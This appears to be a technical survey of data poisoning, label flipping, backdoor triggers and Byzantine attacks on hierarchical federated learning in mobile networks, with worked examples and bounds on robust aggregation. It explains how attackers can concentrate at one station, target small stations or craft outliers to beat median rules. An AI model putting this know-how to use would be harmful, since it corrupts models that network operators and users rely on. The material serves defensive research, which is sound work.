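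| Mode | What an interceptor needs | Parameter after training, if 20% of samples are false (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Stored earlier reports | 0.98, if old and current values have a correlation of 0.9 |
| Identical | No knowledge of the channel | 0.8, if the inputs vary around zero |
| Reversed | Precise knowledge of the current channel | 0.6 |

A real network has many parameters and can fit patterns that one multiplication cannot, so these values only illustrate the direction and order of the effects.

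### Attacks spread widely or aimed at one station

To test the three modes, Fang and colleagues raised the share of attackers among their 1,000 simulated phones from zero to 50%. They either spread the attackers across the network or placed them around one of the ten stations. They also ran the attacks against centralised learning for comparison.

The ranking matched the prediction. Reversal did the most harm by cancelling what the model learned from authentic samples, while outdated data reduced accuracy only slightly. Identical data hurt federated learning considerably more than centralised learning, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the small, less varied set of samples at each station. In a further test with widely spread attackers making up 20% of the total, the effect of identical data fluctuated strongly, which fits the idea that it depends on how varied the samples are.

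The model's error was measured on three sets of data: the authentic samples it had trained on, 200 authentic samples it had never seen, and the poisoned samples, scored against their false labels. In a healthy model, the error is much higher on poisoned samples than on authentic ones, because the model estimates the real channel, which the false labels don't match. A base station can use this gap to find suspicious samples.

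As the share of false samples grows, the model learns more of the false pattern. Its error on poisoned samples falls and its error on authentic samples rises, until eventually the error on authentic samples is larger. In the one-parameter example, with an input of 1, a parameter of 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.16 on an authentic sample and 2.56 on a reversed one. At a parameter of zero, both errors are 1. At −0.2, the error is 1.44 on the authentic sample and 0.64 on the reversed one.

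Beyond the crossing, the model's errors are larger on authentic samples than on poisoned ones. A station that discards the samples with the largest errors, as Fang and colleagues' own data filter does, would then tend to discard authentic samples. When the attackers surrounded one station, the curves crossed at about 30% attackers for reversal and 50% for identical data. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model can no longer detect the attack at that point.

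The error on the unseen authentic samples also rises, so an operator with a set of trusted measurements could still see that the model had become worse, even without knowing which samples were responsible. The two thresholds show that the attack can go undetected, but they come from one small network and one channel simulator, in which the stations hold similar data, so an operator shouldn't use them as safety limits for a real network.

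### How extra samples give a station more weight

Attackers who gather around one station affect the global model in two ways. Their samples make up more of that station's cache and also raise the station's weight under FedAvg.

Fang and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. The stations cache about 2,000 samples per round from 1,000 phones, or two per phone. Suppose 300 hostile phones all stand near one station, while the 700 honest phones are spread evenly over the ten cells. The targeted station receives 140 authentic and 600 false samples, and each of the others receives 140 authentic ones. The targeted station has 740 of the 2,000 samples, so its weight is 37% instead of 10%, and 81% of its data are false.

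Multiplying the two percentages gives 30%, the share of the merged training that is based on false samples. If the macro station weighted all ten stations equally, the share would be only 8%, so FedAvg nearly quadruples the influence of the false data in this example. The calculation is exact when each station takes a single training step and approximate when it takes many.

The rule that every cache must hold at least 200 samples somewhat reduces the effect. The nine other stations would each add 60 samples from the initial training set. If these count towards a station's weight, the targeted station's weight would fall to 29%.

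An interceptor who only alters passing reports can't enlarge the cache. To increase the cache's weight, the interceptor has to invent additional reports that the station accepts as coming from real phones. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) recommends limiting the size of local datasets as an efficient defence against untargeted data poisoning. A limit on samples per phone would do little in the example above, because each hostile phone sends only two. A limit on the whole cache, or on the weight it is given, would work better.

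Fang and colleagues call the aimed attack cost-efficient, but using 300 phones in one cell is still a large operation. The attack is more plausible if the attacker can imitate many phones with a few radios, which depends on how well the network authenticates phones.

### False rewards in a network that saves energy

A second simulation, from *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covers a different task and a different way for false samples to enter the training data. Twenty small base stations learn when to switch to a sleep mode, and a macro station merges their models. Each station records the current traffic, the mode it chose and a reward that rises with data throughput and falls with lost packets and energy use. The model learns to choose modes that bring high rewards.

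The attacker controls the sleep software on three stations and changes the stored records. High rewards are rare but strongly affect what the model learns, so the attacker picks these and flips them from positive to negative. Changing about 5% of the records reduced the network's throughput by 10.2% and its energy efficiency by 3.9%.

When the attacker falsified the three stations' models instead, throughput fell by 36.5% with one method and 69.3% with another. Zhang and colleagues say poisoned data did less damage because a false record has an effect only when the station draws it for a training batch, and because the remaining authentic records keep correcting the model. The comparison isn't quite even, since the poisoning changed only a small part of the data. They acknowledge that more false records would do more damage but expect them to make the attack easier to detect.

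All stations in this design keep the same number of records and have the same weight, so an attacker gains no influence by adding records. As in traffic forecasting, phones can influence the records only through the traffic they generate, which gives an attacker much less precise control than editing the rewards.

### Label flipping and backdoor triggers

Channel estimation and sleep control have numerical targets, but many other models sort their inputs into classes, for example to decide whether network traffic is normal or part of an attack. Attackers usually poison such a model by label flipping, which means changing a sample's label without changing its input. Targeted label flipping always changes one chosen class to another, while untargeted label flipping picks wrong classes at random.

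Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, tested the method on a system that detects attacks on networked sensors and appliances. Hostile participants deliberately mislabeled some of their own training data. Even with a minimal number of them, accuracy fell by 10.53% from its level of 95% without an attack. The errors were mainly in the classes the attackers had targeted. The overall drop in accuracy therefore understates the danger, because an intruder may need the detector to miss only one kind of attack.

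Random flipping can be much less effective. Alqattan and colleagues simulated 100 devices under 20 edge servers, with up to ten devices flipping labels at random. On MNIST, ten such devices raised the error rate by only 0.2%. One likely reason is that random flipping spreads the errors across classes. If an attacker spreads 90 false labels evenly over nine wrong classes, each class gets ten, whereas a targeted attacker puts all 90 into one. The two studies use different data and models, however, so the gap between 10.53% and 0.2% doesn't measure the advantage of targeting.

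Targeted flipping can also fail if honest samples of the same class outnumber the false ones. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses a single server, the attacker relabels pictures of circles as donuts. Relabelling 31 of the 1,381 circles in the training data had almost no effect, and the model classified only three of the 500 test circles (0.6%) as donuts. The attack worked only when the attacker relabelled most of the circles. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, also cites work in which merging diluted the signal from false labels enough to make the attack largely ineffective.

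A backdoor avoids much of this competition. The attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and labels them with a class of its choice. Honest samples don't contain the trigger, so they provide little evidence against the link between trigger and class, and the model can learn it without getting worse at anything else. According to the review, this makes backdoors harder to detect than flipped labels. In Alqattan and colleagues' hierarchical system, too, accuracy on clean images stayed roughly constant as they added hostile devices, while the backdoor succeeded more often.

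A client that uploads samples to a training station supplies both the input and the label, so a rogue phone could also plant a trigger. Fang and colleagues did not test this for channel estimation, but in principle an attacker could use an unusual pattern in the received pilots as the trigger and pair it with a false channel. The station's average error on ordinary samples might then show little sign of the attack.

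## When poisoned data have the same effect as a malicious model

If enough hostile phones send false data to an honest base station, most of its training samples are false, and the model it sends up the hierarchy may be as harmful as one an attacker made up. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a poisoning attack aimed at one station as similar to a malicious local model. If this holds generally, securing the stations without checking their samples gives little protection, and a defence against either threat should also stop the other.

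A malicious trainer can do anything that poisoned data can do, because it can train on false samples and send the result. It is harder to establish whether an attacker who only supplies samples can make an honest station send whatever a malicious trainer would have sent. Published theoretical results on this question seem to conflict, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the samples and the server.

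### An example with a straight line

The one-parameter model that Fang and colleagues use for false channel data also works here as an illustration. A station fits the line $y = wx$ by least squares to data that average zero, and the true slope is $w^{*}$. If an attacker reverses the sign of a fraction $r$ of the labels, the station learns

$$w = (1-r)\,w^{*} - r\,w^{*} = (1-2r)\,w^{*}$$

With 30% of the labels reversed, the slope is $0.4w^{*}$. At 50% it is zero, and at 100% it is $-w^{*}$.

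Suppose ten stations have equal weight and the attacker has reversed every label at one of them. FedAvg gives $(9w^{*} - w^{*})/10 = 0.8w^{*}$, so the global slope is a fifth too low. A malicious trainer at that station can send $-9w^{*}$, which brings the average to zero.

An honest station would also send $-9w^{*}$ if every label in its cache were $-9w^{*}x$. Least squares fits these labels as well as true ones, so false data can reproduce the malicious model exactly. But the false labels would have to be nine times as large as the true ones. If true labels lie between −1 and 1, the false ones range from −9 to 9, and a simple range check would reject most of them.

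With a range check, the attacker's best option is to send the most extreme label the station accepts. If the true slope is 1 and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this gives the station a slope of −1.5. The global slope is then 0.75, slightly worse than with reversed labels but far from zero.

### The equivalence theorem

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, false data can achieve whatever false gradients can. This answers critics who consider the Byzantine threat model unrealistic when trusted parties own the machines that train the model, much as Fang and colleagues argue for base stations.

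Their setting is personalized federated learning, in which every participant keeps a model of its own and the server maintains a global model that ties them together. In a mobile network, each station could have an estimator adapted to its own area. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_n$ is participant $n$'s personal model, $D_n$ is the participant's dataset, $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures the model's errors, and $\rho$ is the global model. The second sum penalizes differences between the personal models and the global one. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal models move closer together, and in the limit the method becomes ordinary federated learning with one shared model. The theorem also covers a penalty that grows with the distance instead of its square, and a smoothed version of that penalty.

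The theorem concerns an attacker who controls one participant and wants to move the global model to a chosen target. The attacker can do this with a convergent sequence of false gradients if and only if the participant can bring the model as close to the target as the attacker likes by following the protocol correctly on some dataset.

The proof assumes that each participant's loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that the step size stays constant. It also assumes local PAC* learning, which means that if a participant labels enough samples according to some model, its personal model will, with high probability, end up close to that one, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear regression and logistic regression, a standard method for classification, have this property under mild conditions on the data.

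The proof uses an intermediate step called a model attack, in which the hostile participant picks one false personal model and keeps it throughout training. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle at a value $g$ and the global model settles at the target $\theta^{\dagger}$. With the squared penalty, a participant with the fixed model

$$\theta^{\text{false}} = \theta^{\dagger} - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

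would send exactly $g$ at that point, so this fixed model holds the global model at the target. The attacker then draws random inputs and labels them with the false model. By the local PAC* property, a participant that trains on enough of these samples learns nearly the same model, and the global model ends up close to the target.

In the straight-line example, if nine honest participants have learned a slope of 1 and the target is 0, their gradients at the target add up to $-18\lambda$. The attacker has to send $18\lambda$ to cancel them. The formula then gives a false model of −9, the same as before.

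The theorem compares only the final models, so changing gradients from round to round gives the attacker no advantage here. If training converges, convexity ensures that it has reached a minimum of the overall loss, so an attacker who knows the final model can prepare a dataset in advance that leads to it. The theorem does not cover attackers who prevent convergence or do damage only during training. It also does not limit how many samples the attacker needs or how unusual they may look.

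Farhadkhani and colleagues use this equivalence to turn known limits on Byzantine-resilient learning into limits under data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ participants supply false data, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest difference between two honest models. This limit is one ninth of the largest difference if one station out of ten is poisoned, and three sevenths if three are. If half or more of the participants are hostile, no such guarantee is possible.

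These limits are minor when the honest stations would all learn nearly the same model. They are more serious when stations serve very different areas, because the server then cannot reliably distinguish an unusual area from an attack.

### Turning a false model into false samples

For linear regression with the squared penalty, one poisoned sample is enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues set its input to the sum of the gradients that the honest participants would send if the global model were already at the target. They choose the label so that the false model's prediction is off by exactly one. The sample's gradient then equals its input, which is the gradient the attacker needs to hold the false model in place.

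This works because large inputs have a disproportionate effect on least squares. In the straight-line example, a sample with an input of 10 counts as much as a hundred samples with an input of 1. But the required input grows in proportion to the number of participants, and the required label grows with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch the sample in a system with many participants. The attacker can avoid such large inputs by spreading the attack over many samples, but the number of samples needed also grows with the square of the number of participants.

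In classification, however, the labels are class names, so the attacker cannot make them very large. Teaching a false model with large parameters instead requires very consistent labels and may take a great many samples. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduced the number of samples by using images close to the boundary where the false model assigns the classes equal probability. Labels for these images give much more information about the boundary's position than labels for clear cases.

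They tested this on MNIST with ten honest participants, each with 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The attacker first ran a gradient attack, which estimates the honest participants' combined gradient from the last change in the global model, cancels it and pushes the model towards the target. The attack needs only the global models, the step sizes and the target. It succeeded against the penalty on squared distance but failed against the penalty on unsquared distance, which limits the size of each participant's gradient.

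They then converted the false model into data to attack training with the squared penalty. The global model learned the shifted labels with only 2,000 false samples to 60,000 honest ones, or one for every 30. In other experiments, attacks that relabel ordinary pictures seem to need a much higher proportion of false samples.

Two features of the test helped the attacker. First, the false images were synthetic, and some of their pixel values were outside the valid range. Images with only valid values were equally effective, but the attacker needed significantly more of them. Second, the penalty gives each participant the same weight regardless of how much data it has. The attacker's 2,000 samples therefore had a weight of one eleventh (9%), whereas FedAvg would have given them about 3%.

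The theorem does not generally apply to deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, so a dataset does not determine a single set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still applies if earlier training has fixed all layers except the last, and the last layer performs a linear regression or classification. The attacker then needs inputs for which the fixed layers output chosen values. A generative network might be able to create such inputs in some applications. In their test on a deep network with CIFAR-10 images, they used the gradient attack on the last layer.

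### Training error in the worst case

In the worst case, poisoned data may do about as much harm as a malicious model, even if they cannot reproduce every false model. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) examines, for a single shared model, whether defending against Byzantine participants is excessive if attackers can only falsify data.

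They measure how far the honest participants' average loss remains above its minimum after training. Suppose $f$ of $n$ participants, fewer than half, have entirely false datasets. No algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can then guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest participants' gradients differ from each other, and $\mu$ describes how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. The result does not require convexity, although the condition behind $\mu$ still excludes many neural networks.

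The proof of this limit uses two situations that look identical to the server. In one, a few stations send unusual updates because an attacker has poisoned their data. In the other, those stations are honest and serve an unusual area, while the poisoned stations are among the majority. Whatever the server does, it will be wrong in at least one of these situations.

Even when hostile participants can send anything at all, the error stays within the same order as with poisoned data, provided that there is a suitable robust rule and honest participants send running averages of their recent gradients.

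Errors of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. For one hostile station out of ten, their formula guarantees a remaining error of at most about $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$, whereas the expression above gives $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$. The theorem therefore does not rule out one attack doing much more damage than the other in a network of this size.

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) also consider attackers who falsify only part of a dataset, as hostile phones near a base station often would. If $f$ participants have entirely false data, and $b$ of the $m$ samples at every other participant may be false, the best achievable error is of the order of

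$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds how much the gradients of individual samples vary within one participant's data. An attacker with enough false samples to fill a tenth of the network's cache space can fill one cache out of ten or a tenth of every cache. According to the formula, filling one cache does more damage if stations differ from each other more than samples within a station do. If stations have similar data, as in Fang and colleagues' simulation, spreading the false samples across all caches may do more damage.

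These are limits on the best possible defence. With plain averaging, the straight-line example gives $0.8w^{*}$ whether one of the ten stations has all its labels reversed or all ten have 10% of theirs reversed.

### When the plain average beats robust rules

The worst case may be a poor guide if attackers can only change labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that a plain average can be a better choice than a robust aggregator against such attacks if the honest participants' data differ enough.

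For example, suppose that five honest stations have learned a slope of 1, four honest stations have learned a slope of 2, and a tenth station has learned −1 from false labels. The average of the honest slopes is 1.44. The average of all ten is 1.2, while the median is 1 because the four higher slopes don't affect it. The median therefore differs from the honest average by 0.44, and the average of all ten differs by only 0.24.

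If the last station sends −9, the average falls to 0.4 while the median stays at 1, so the median is now better. The median is also better if all nine honest stations have learned the same slope, because it then equals that slope. The plain average is therefore better than the median only when the damage one participant can do is limited and the honest participants differ widely.

Peng and colleagues express these conditions with two numbers: $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average, and $A$, the largest distance between a poisoned participant's gradient and that same average. If a share $\delta$ of the participants is poisoned, the plain average's error after long training is at most of the order of $\delta^2A^2$. No practical algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2$ times the smaller of $A^2$ and $\xi^2$, so the plain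 average achieves the best possible order when $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. They measure this error by the squared length of the remaining gradient, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024).

$A$ has no limit for a malicious trainer, but it does for false labels in softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. Each sample's gradient is its input multiplied by the difference between each class's predicted probability and its label, which is 0 or 1. This difference is never larger than 1, so a false label cannot produce an extreme gradient if the input is ordinary.

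The table compares the guarantees when $A$ and $\xi$ are about the same size. Centered clipping limits how far an update can pull the result, and FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. The table omits constant factors, so it shows only how quickly each bound grows.

| Rule | Order of the error bound | With 10% poisoned | With 30% poisoned |
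|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.02\,\xi^2$ | $9\,\xi^2$ |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.1\,\xi^2$ | $0.3\,\xi^2$ |

With few poisoned participants, the trimmed mean and FABA also achieve the best possible order. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that a rule does worse in practice, so the experiments matter.

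Peng and colleagues simulated ten participants, one of which had false labels. The attacker either replaced each digit $b$ with $9-b$ or chose the label to which the current global model assigned the lowest probability. The models were a softmax regression and a small neural network trained on MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

When each class of images was held by a single participant, the plain average was the most accurate rule in every case, although the attack still reduced its accuracy. The trimmed mean failed on the two neural networks. A robust rule can do great harm in this setting because discarding one honest participant may remove the only source of information about a class. The measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ were also close to each other, as the theory assumes.

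The plain average lost its advantage when participants' data were more alike. With softmax regression and similarly distributed data, it was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. With moderately different data, FABA and LFighter (a defence designed for flipped labels) did best. In another test on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied how much participants' data differed and the share of flipped labels. The plain average consistently did best only when participants' data differed most. At the next level of difference, it did best unless the attacker flipped every label.

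These results give an operator little reason to use plain averaging for channel estimation. Fang and colleagues expect small stations to have fairly similar data, because each covers a limited area and the sites do not differ much. Channel estimation also uses squared errors, so a label a hundred times too large can produce a gradient about a hundred times too large. The limit on $A$ then depends on whether the station checks the range of its samples.

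Peng and colleagues also assume that all participants have the same number of samples. Under FedAvg, extra samples can raise a surrounded station's weight, for example from 10% to 37%. The error bound of the average grows with the square of that weight, so in this example the bound would rise about fourteenfold.

### Errors on data the model has not seen

Attacks can also make a model do worse on new data, even when it fits the honest training data well. Experiments have repeatedly found lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. Better-designed Byzantine attacks may explain part of this difference, but Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* that they do not explain all of it.

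They study how stable training is, meaning how much the loss on any sample can change when someone replaces one honest training sample. A model that depends heavily on individual samples may have learned their peculiarities. The average gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is never larger than this measure of instability.

Most of the analysis uses a robust rule called SMEA, which finds the $n-f$ gradients that agree most closely and averages them. An example adapted from the paper's proof shows how poisoned data can make this rule unstable. Three participants send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and the third has false data. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets about 0.5. If replacing one of the first participant's hundred samples changes that participant's gradient to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the average is about −0.5.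 Changing a single honest sample has reversed the direction of training, and this can happen at every step.

For a convex loss with gradients no longer than $C$, Boudou and colleagues show that the instability under data poisoning is at most

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)$$

after $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, with $m$ samples per participant. They also construct cases that reach this order, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. The second term is there without an attack, and the first is the additional instability from poisoned data. Under Byzantine attacks, if at least a third of the participants are hostile, the additional instability can instead reach the order of

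$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

times the same factor. With four hostile stations out of ten, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. The gap grows as the number of hostile participants approaches half.

A Byzantine participant can do more damage than poisoned data because it can adapt. In Boudou and colleagues' attack, the Byzantine participants look at an honest participant's first gradient and then push the model further in the direction it has started to move. They keep their values just close enough to the honest ones for SMEA to accept them. A Byzantine participant can also change its message completely after a slight change in the model. Poisoned data can't do this, because in this analysis they stay fixed throughout training and produce genuine gradients of a smooth loss, which change only slightly when the model changes slightly.

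For one family of data distributions, Boudou and colleagues show that the error on new data is proportional to the instability. If between a third and half of the participants are hostile, the ratio of the errors under the two attacks is at least of the order of

$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f\,(n-2f)}}$$

This expression is 2 when a third are hostile and exceeds $\sqrt{n}/2$ just below half.

When fewer than a third of participants are hostile, the gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning may largely close. Boudou and colleagues' strongest lower bound for Byzantine attacks is then of the order of $f/(n-2f)$, less than twice the corresponding value for data poisoning. With one hostile station out of ten, the two expressions are 0.125 and 0.111. They suspect that this bound cannot be improved for gradient descent with SMEA, but have not proved it. In their simulation with 15 participants, the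 Byzantine attack did more damage for every number of attackers from one to seven, so some gap probably remains.

The proven separation therefore requires at least four hostile stations in a network of ten, which would be a very serious compromise. It also relies on an artificial case in which each participant has only one training sample, whereas Fang and colleagues' stations have about 200. Boudou and colleagues expect similar results for methods such as FedAvg, in which participants take many steps between merges, but they analyse only single steps.

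Their result is compatible with that of Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), who mainly compare training error and assume that honest participants draw fresh samples at every step. Under this assumption, the two threats also lead to comparable errors on new data in the long run. Fang and colleagues' stations only partly meet this assumption, because they refill their caches every round but go through each cache 100 times.

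Boudou and colleagues object that the 2022 equivalence theorem covers only learning without a robust aggregation rule at the server. The penalty on plain distance limits each participant's influence, but the theorem does not cover a server that compares updates and discards some of them.

### What decides whether false samples are enough

For a base station, the answer depends first on how much of the training data the attacker supplies. The equivalence theorem lets the attacker choose a participant's entire dataset. If a station also has authentic samples, the false ones have to counteract them as well. In the straight-line example with ten equally weighted stations, suppose a share $p$ of one station's samples is false. To bring the global slope to zero, these samples must teach a slope of

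$$-\frac{10-p}{p}\,w^{*}$$

| Share of the station's samples that is false | Size of the false labels compared with true ones |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 times |
| 50% | 19 times |
| 20% | 49 times |
| 10% | 99 times |

An attacker who supplies fewer samples has to make them more extreme, which makes them easier to spot. A range check can therefore make poisoned data much weaker than a malicious model, even if it catches none of the reversed labels. Many of the false values in Fang and colleagues' reverse mode, for example, look ordinary.

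Boudou and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses all the false data before training. Phones that upload new samples each round can instead change their samples in response to the model, as the attacker does in Peng and colleagues' second labelling method. To do this, they need access to the current model or at least its outputs, which they may get if they run the finished channel estimator themselves. Even then, an honest station computes real gradients from the samples, so the attacker has less control than a malicious trainer.

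The equivalence theorem also requires convexity, so it does not cover Fang and colleagues' estimator, a convolutional network in which the stations train all three layers. Poisoned data may still be as strong as a malicious local model in this setting, but there is no proof that they are. Fang and colleagues did not run a malicious local model alongside their aimed attack, so their simulation does not measure how similar the two are.

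FedAvg weights stations by dataset size, so an attacker can also match the effect of a malicious model by adding more poisoned data. A station with a tenth of the weight has to send $-9w^{*}$ to bring the global slope to zero, but one with half of the weight only has to send $-w^{*}$, which it learns from reversed labels of ordinary size. More generally, if an attacker adds as many reversed samples as there are authentic ones in the whole network, FedAvg brings the slope to zero with every label in range. If the server limits each station's weight to a tenth, an attacker who surrounds one station again needs labels at least nine times too large.

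## How the extra tier dilutes or concentrates an attack

In a hierarchy, the damage depends on where attackers connect as well as on how many there are. Suppose ten stations serve 100 devices each, and 50 of the 1,000 devices are hostile. If the attackers spread out evenly, they make up 5% of the devices at every station. If they all connect to one station, they make up half of its devices.

Whether gathering at one station helps the attackers depends on how each tier merges updates. Suppose every honest device sends the same model change $\Delta$, and every attacker sends $-\Delta$. If the stations and the top server both take averages, the attackers' position makes no difference. When the attackers are spread evenly, every station reports $0.95\Delta - 0.05\Delta = 0.9\Delta$, so the global change is also $0.9\Delta$. When they are all at one station, that station reports zero and the other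 nine report $\Delta$, so the average is again $0.9\Delta$.

The attackers' placement matters if the stations take a median. Attackers spread across the stations have no effect, because the middle value at every station is still $\Delta$. Attackers gathered at one station still cancel its change, because the median of its 100 values is halfway between the two middle ones, here $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If one more device at that station is also an attacker, the station reports $-\Delta$ and the global average falls to $0.8\Delta$. If the top server also takes a median, this station doesn't affect the result, which is $\Delta$.

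Even with plain averaging, a device has the same influence at any station only if the top server weights each station by the amount of data its devices hold and each station merges only once per global round. If the server weights all stations equally, a device at a station that serves ten devices has ten times the influence of a device at a station that serves 100. If a station merges several times per global round, as in HierFAVG, the honest devices in an attacked cell keep training from a model that the attackers have already changed.

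### Medians at both tiers

The breakdown point of a merging rule is the smallest share of false values that lets attackers push its result as far as they like. A single false value is enough for an average, but attackers must falsify more than half of the values to do this to the median of an odd number of values.

In a network of 11 stations with 101 devices each, there are 1,111 devices. If a single server took the median of all their updates, an attacker would need 556 devices to control it. With one median at each station and another at the top, the attacker needs to control six stations, which takes 51 devices at each. The total is 6 × 51 = 306 devices, or 27.5%, so the extra tier lowers the number of devices the attacker needs by almost half.

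Statisticians call a median of medians a remedian and use it to estimate the median of a long stream of numbers. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) analyses its breakdown point for groups of equal size. With $b$ values in each group and $k$ tiers of medians, the attacker needs at least half of the values at every tier, which is a share of

$$\left(\frac{\lceil b/2 \rceil}{b}\right)^{k}$$

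The brackets round up to a whole number. With groups of 11, this share is 55% for one tier, 30% for two, 16% for three and 9% for four. The paper concludes that adding tiers "decimates robustness". Its analysis covers single numbers, but the same calculation applies to each parameter of a model when the servers use the coordinate-wise median. The same hostile devices can attack all parameters at once.

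The table shows how many attackers it takes to break each combination of rules in the network of 1,111 devices. The counts apply when the top server gives all stations equal weight and nothing limits the size of an update.

| Stations take | Top server takes | Fewest attackers | Share of devices | Where they must connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1 | 0.1% | Anywhere |
| Average | Median | 6 | 0.5% | One at each of six stations |
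| Median | Average | 51 | 4.6% | All at one station |
| Median | Median | 306 | 27.5% | 51 at each of six stations |
| (No stations) | Median of all devices | 556 | 50.0% | Anywhere |

The attackers' best placement therefore depends on which tier uses the median. They do best by spreading across as many stations as possible if the top tier uses it, and by gathering until they hold a majority at one station if the stations do.

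Medians at both tiers protect better than a flat median against attackers who cannot choose their position, but worse against those who can. With two tiers, 306 attackers can succeed, but only if they are divided among the stations exactly as the table shows. Far more can fail if they are badly placed. If attackers fill five stations completely and hold 50 of the 101 devices at each of the other six, they control 805 devices, or 72% of the network, and the top median still lies within the range of honest values. A flat median breaks down at 556 attackers.

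Malware that infects phones at random is of the former kind. If 306 of the 1,111 devices were hostile and randomly placed, a station would have about 28 hostile devices on average. It would be extremely unlikely for even one station to have 51, and the attacker needs six stations with that many.

An attacker who can choose which stations to target will prefer those with few devices. Suppose five of the 11 stations serve 197 devices each and the other six serve only 21 each, for the same total of 1,111 devices. Eleven devices are enough to control a small station, so 66 devices, or 5.9% of the total, can control all six small stations and therefore the median at the top server. The top server could give more weight to stations with more devices, but it would then rely on the device counts that the stations report.

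Attackers can also do harm before a rule breaks down, because they can shift the median within the range of honest values. That range is wide when data are heterogeneous. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) tested this with a single server and ten honest participants, each of which held images of a different MNIST digit. Between one and nine hostile participants flipped signs. Training failed before hostile participants made up a quarter of the total, although existing theory puts the failure point at half.

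If each tier of the example network failed when a quarter of its participants were compromised, an attacker would need only 26 devices at each of three stations, or 78 devices in total (7%) instead of 306. This figure is pessimistic because few real networks are as divided as one in which each participant has data for only a single digit. Still, weaknesses at the two tiers multiply, so a modest loss of robustness at each can produce a large loss overall.

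### Averages at the stations and a median at the top

If stations average their devices' changes and only the top server takes a median, six hostile devices at six different stations can control the result. Each device can move its station's average to any value by sending a change 101 times as large as the one it wants. Six of the 11 stations then report the attacker's value, so that value is the median.

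This combination resembles the defence in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017). There, a server divides the participating machines into batches, averages the gradients in each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. One hostile machine can spoil only one batch, so the method works as long as most batches contain no hostile machine.

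The server in that method can set the number of batches according to the expected number of attackers. To withstand 50 attackers among 1,111 devices, it could form 101 batches of 11 devices, so at least 51 would remain clean. A mobile network with 11 stations has only 11 batches and withstands only five attackers, unless each station reports several partial averages.

Despite this drawback, averaging updates before applying a robust rule can make outliers easier to detect, because averages of several honest updates resemble each other more than single updates do. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) analyses a method that shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. But with groups of $s$ updates, the share of groups that contain a hostile update can be up to $s$ times the share of hostile participants.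 If 5% of participants are hostile and the rule tolerates 25%, each group can contain up to five updates. Groups of five reduce the expected squared difference between honest averages to about a fifth of that between single honest updates.

A base station in the example averages 101 updates, so 0.5% of the devices, one at each of half the stations, can spoil half of the averages. Averaging by station may also bring less benefit than averaging shuffled groups, because shuffling mixes different kinds of data in each group, while a station's devices share a location and often similar data. The stations' averages can therefore still differ a lot, which makes a false average harder to detect.

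Limiting each update's length to $C$ would weaken the six-device attack, because each device could then move its station's average by at most $C/101$.

### What happened with two, three and four levels

In 2024, Alqattan and colleagues compared hierarchies with two, three and four levels, using the 100 simulated devices described earlier. In the two-level version, the devices report directly to the cloud. The three-level version puts 20 regional servers between the devices and the cloud. These servers correspond to base stations, and each has five devices. The four-level version adds four servers above the regional ones, each of which merges five regional models. All servers use FedAvg, so no tier uses a robust aggregation rule.

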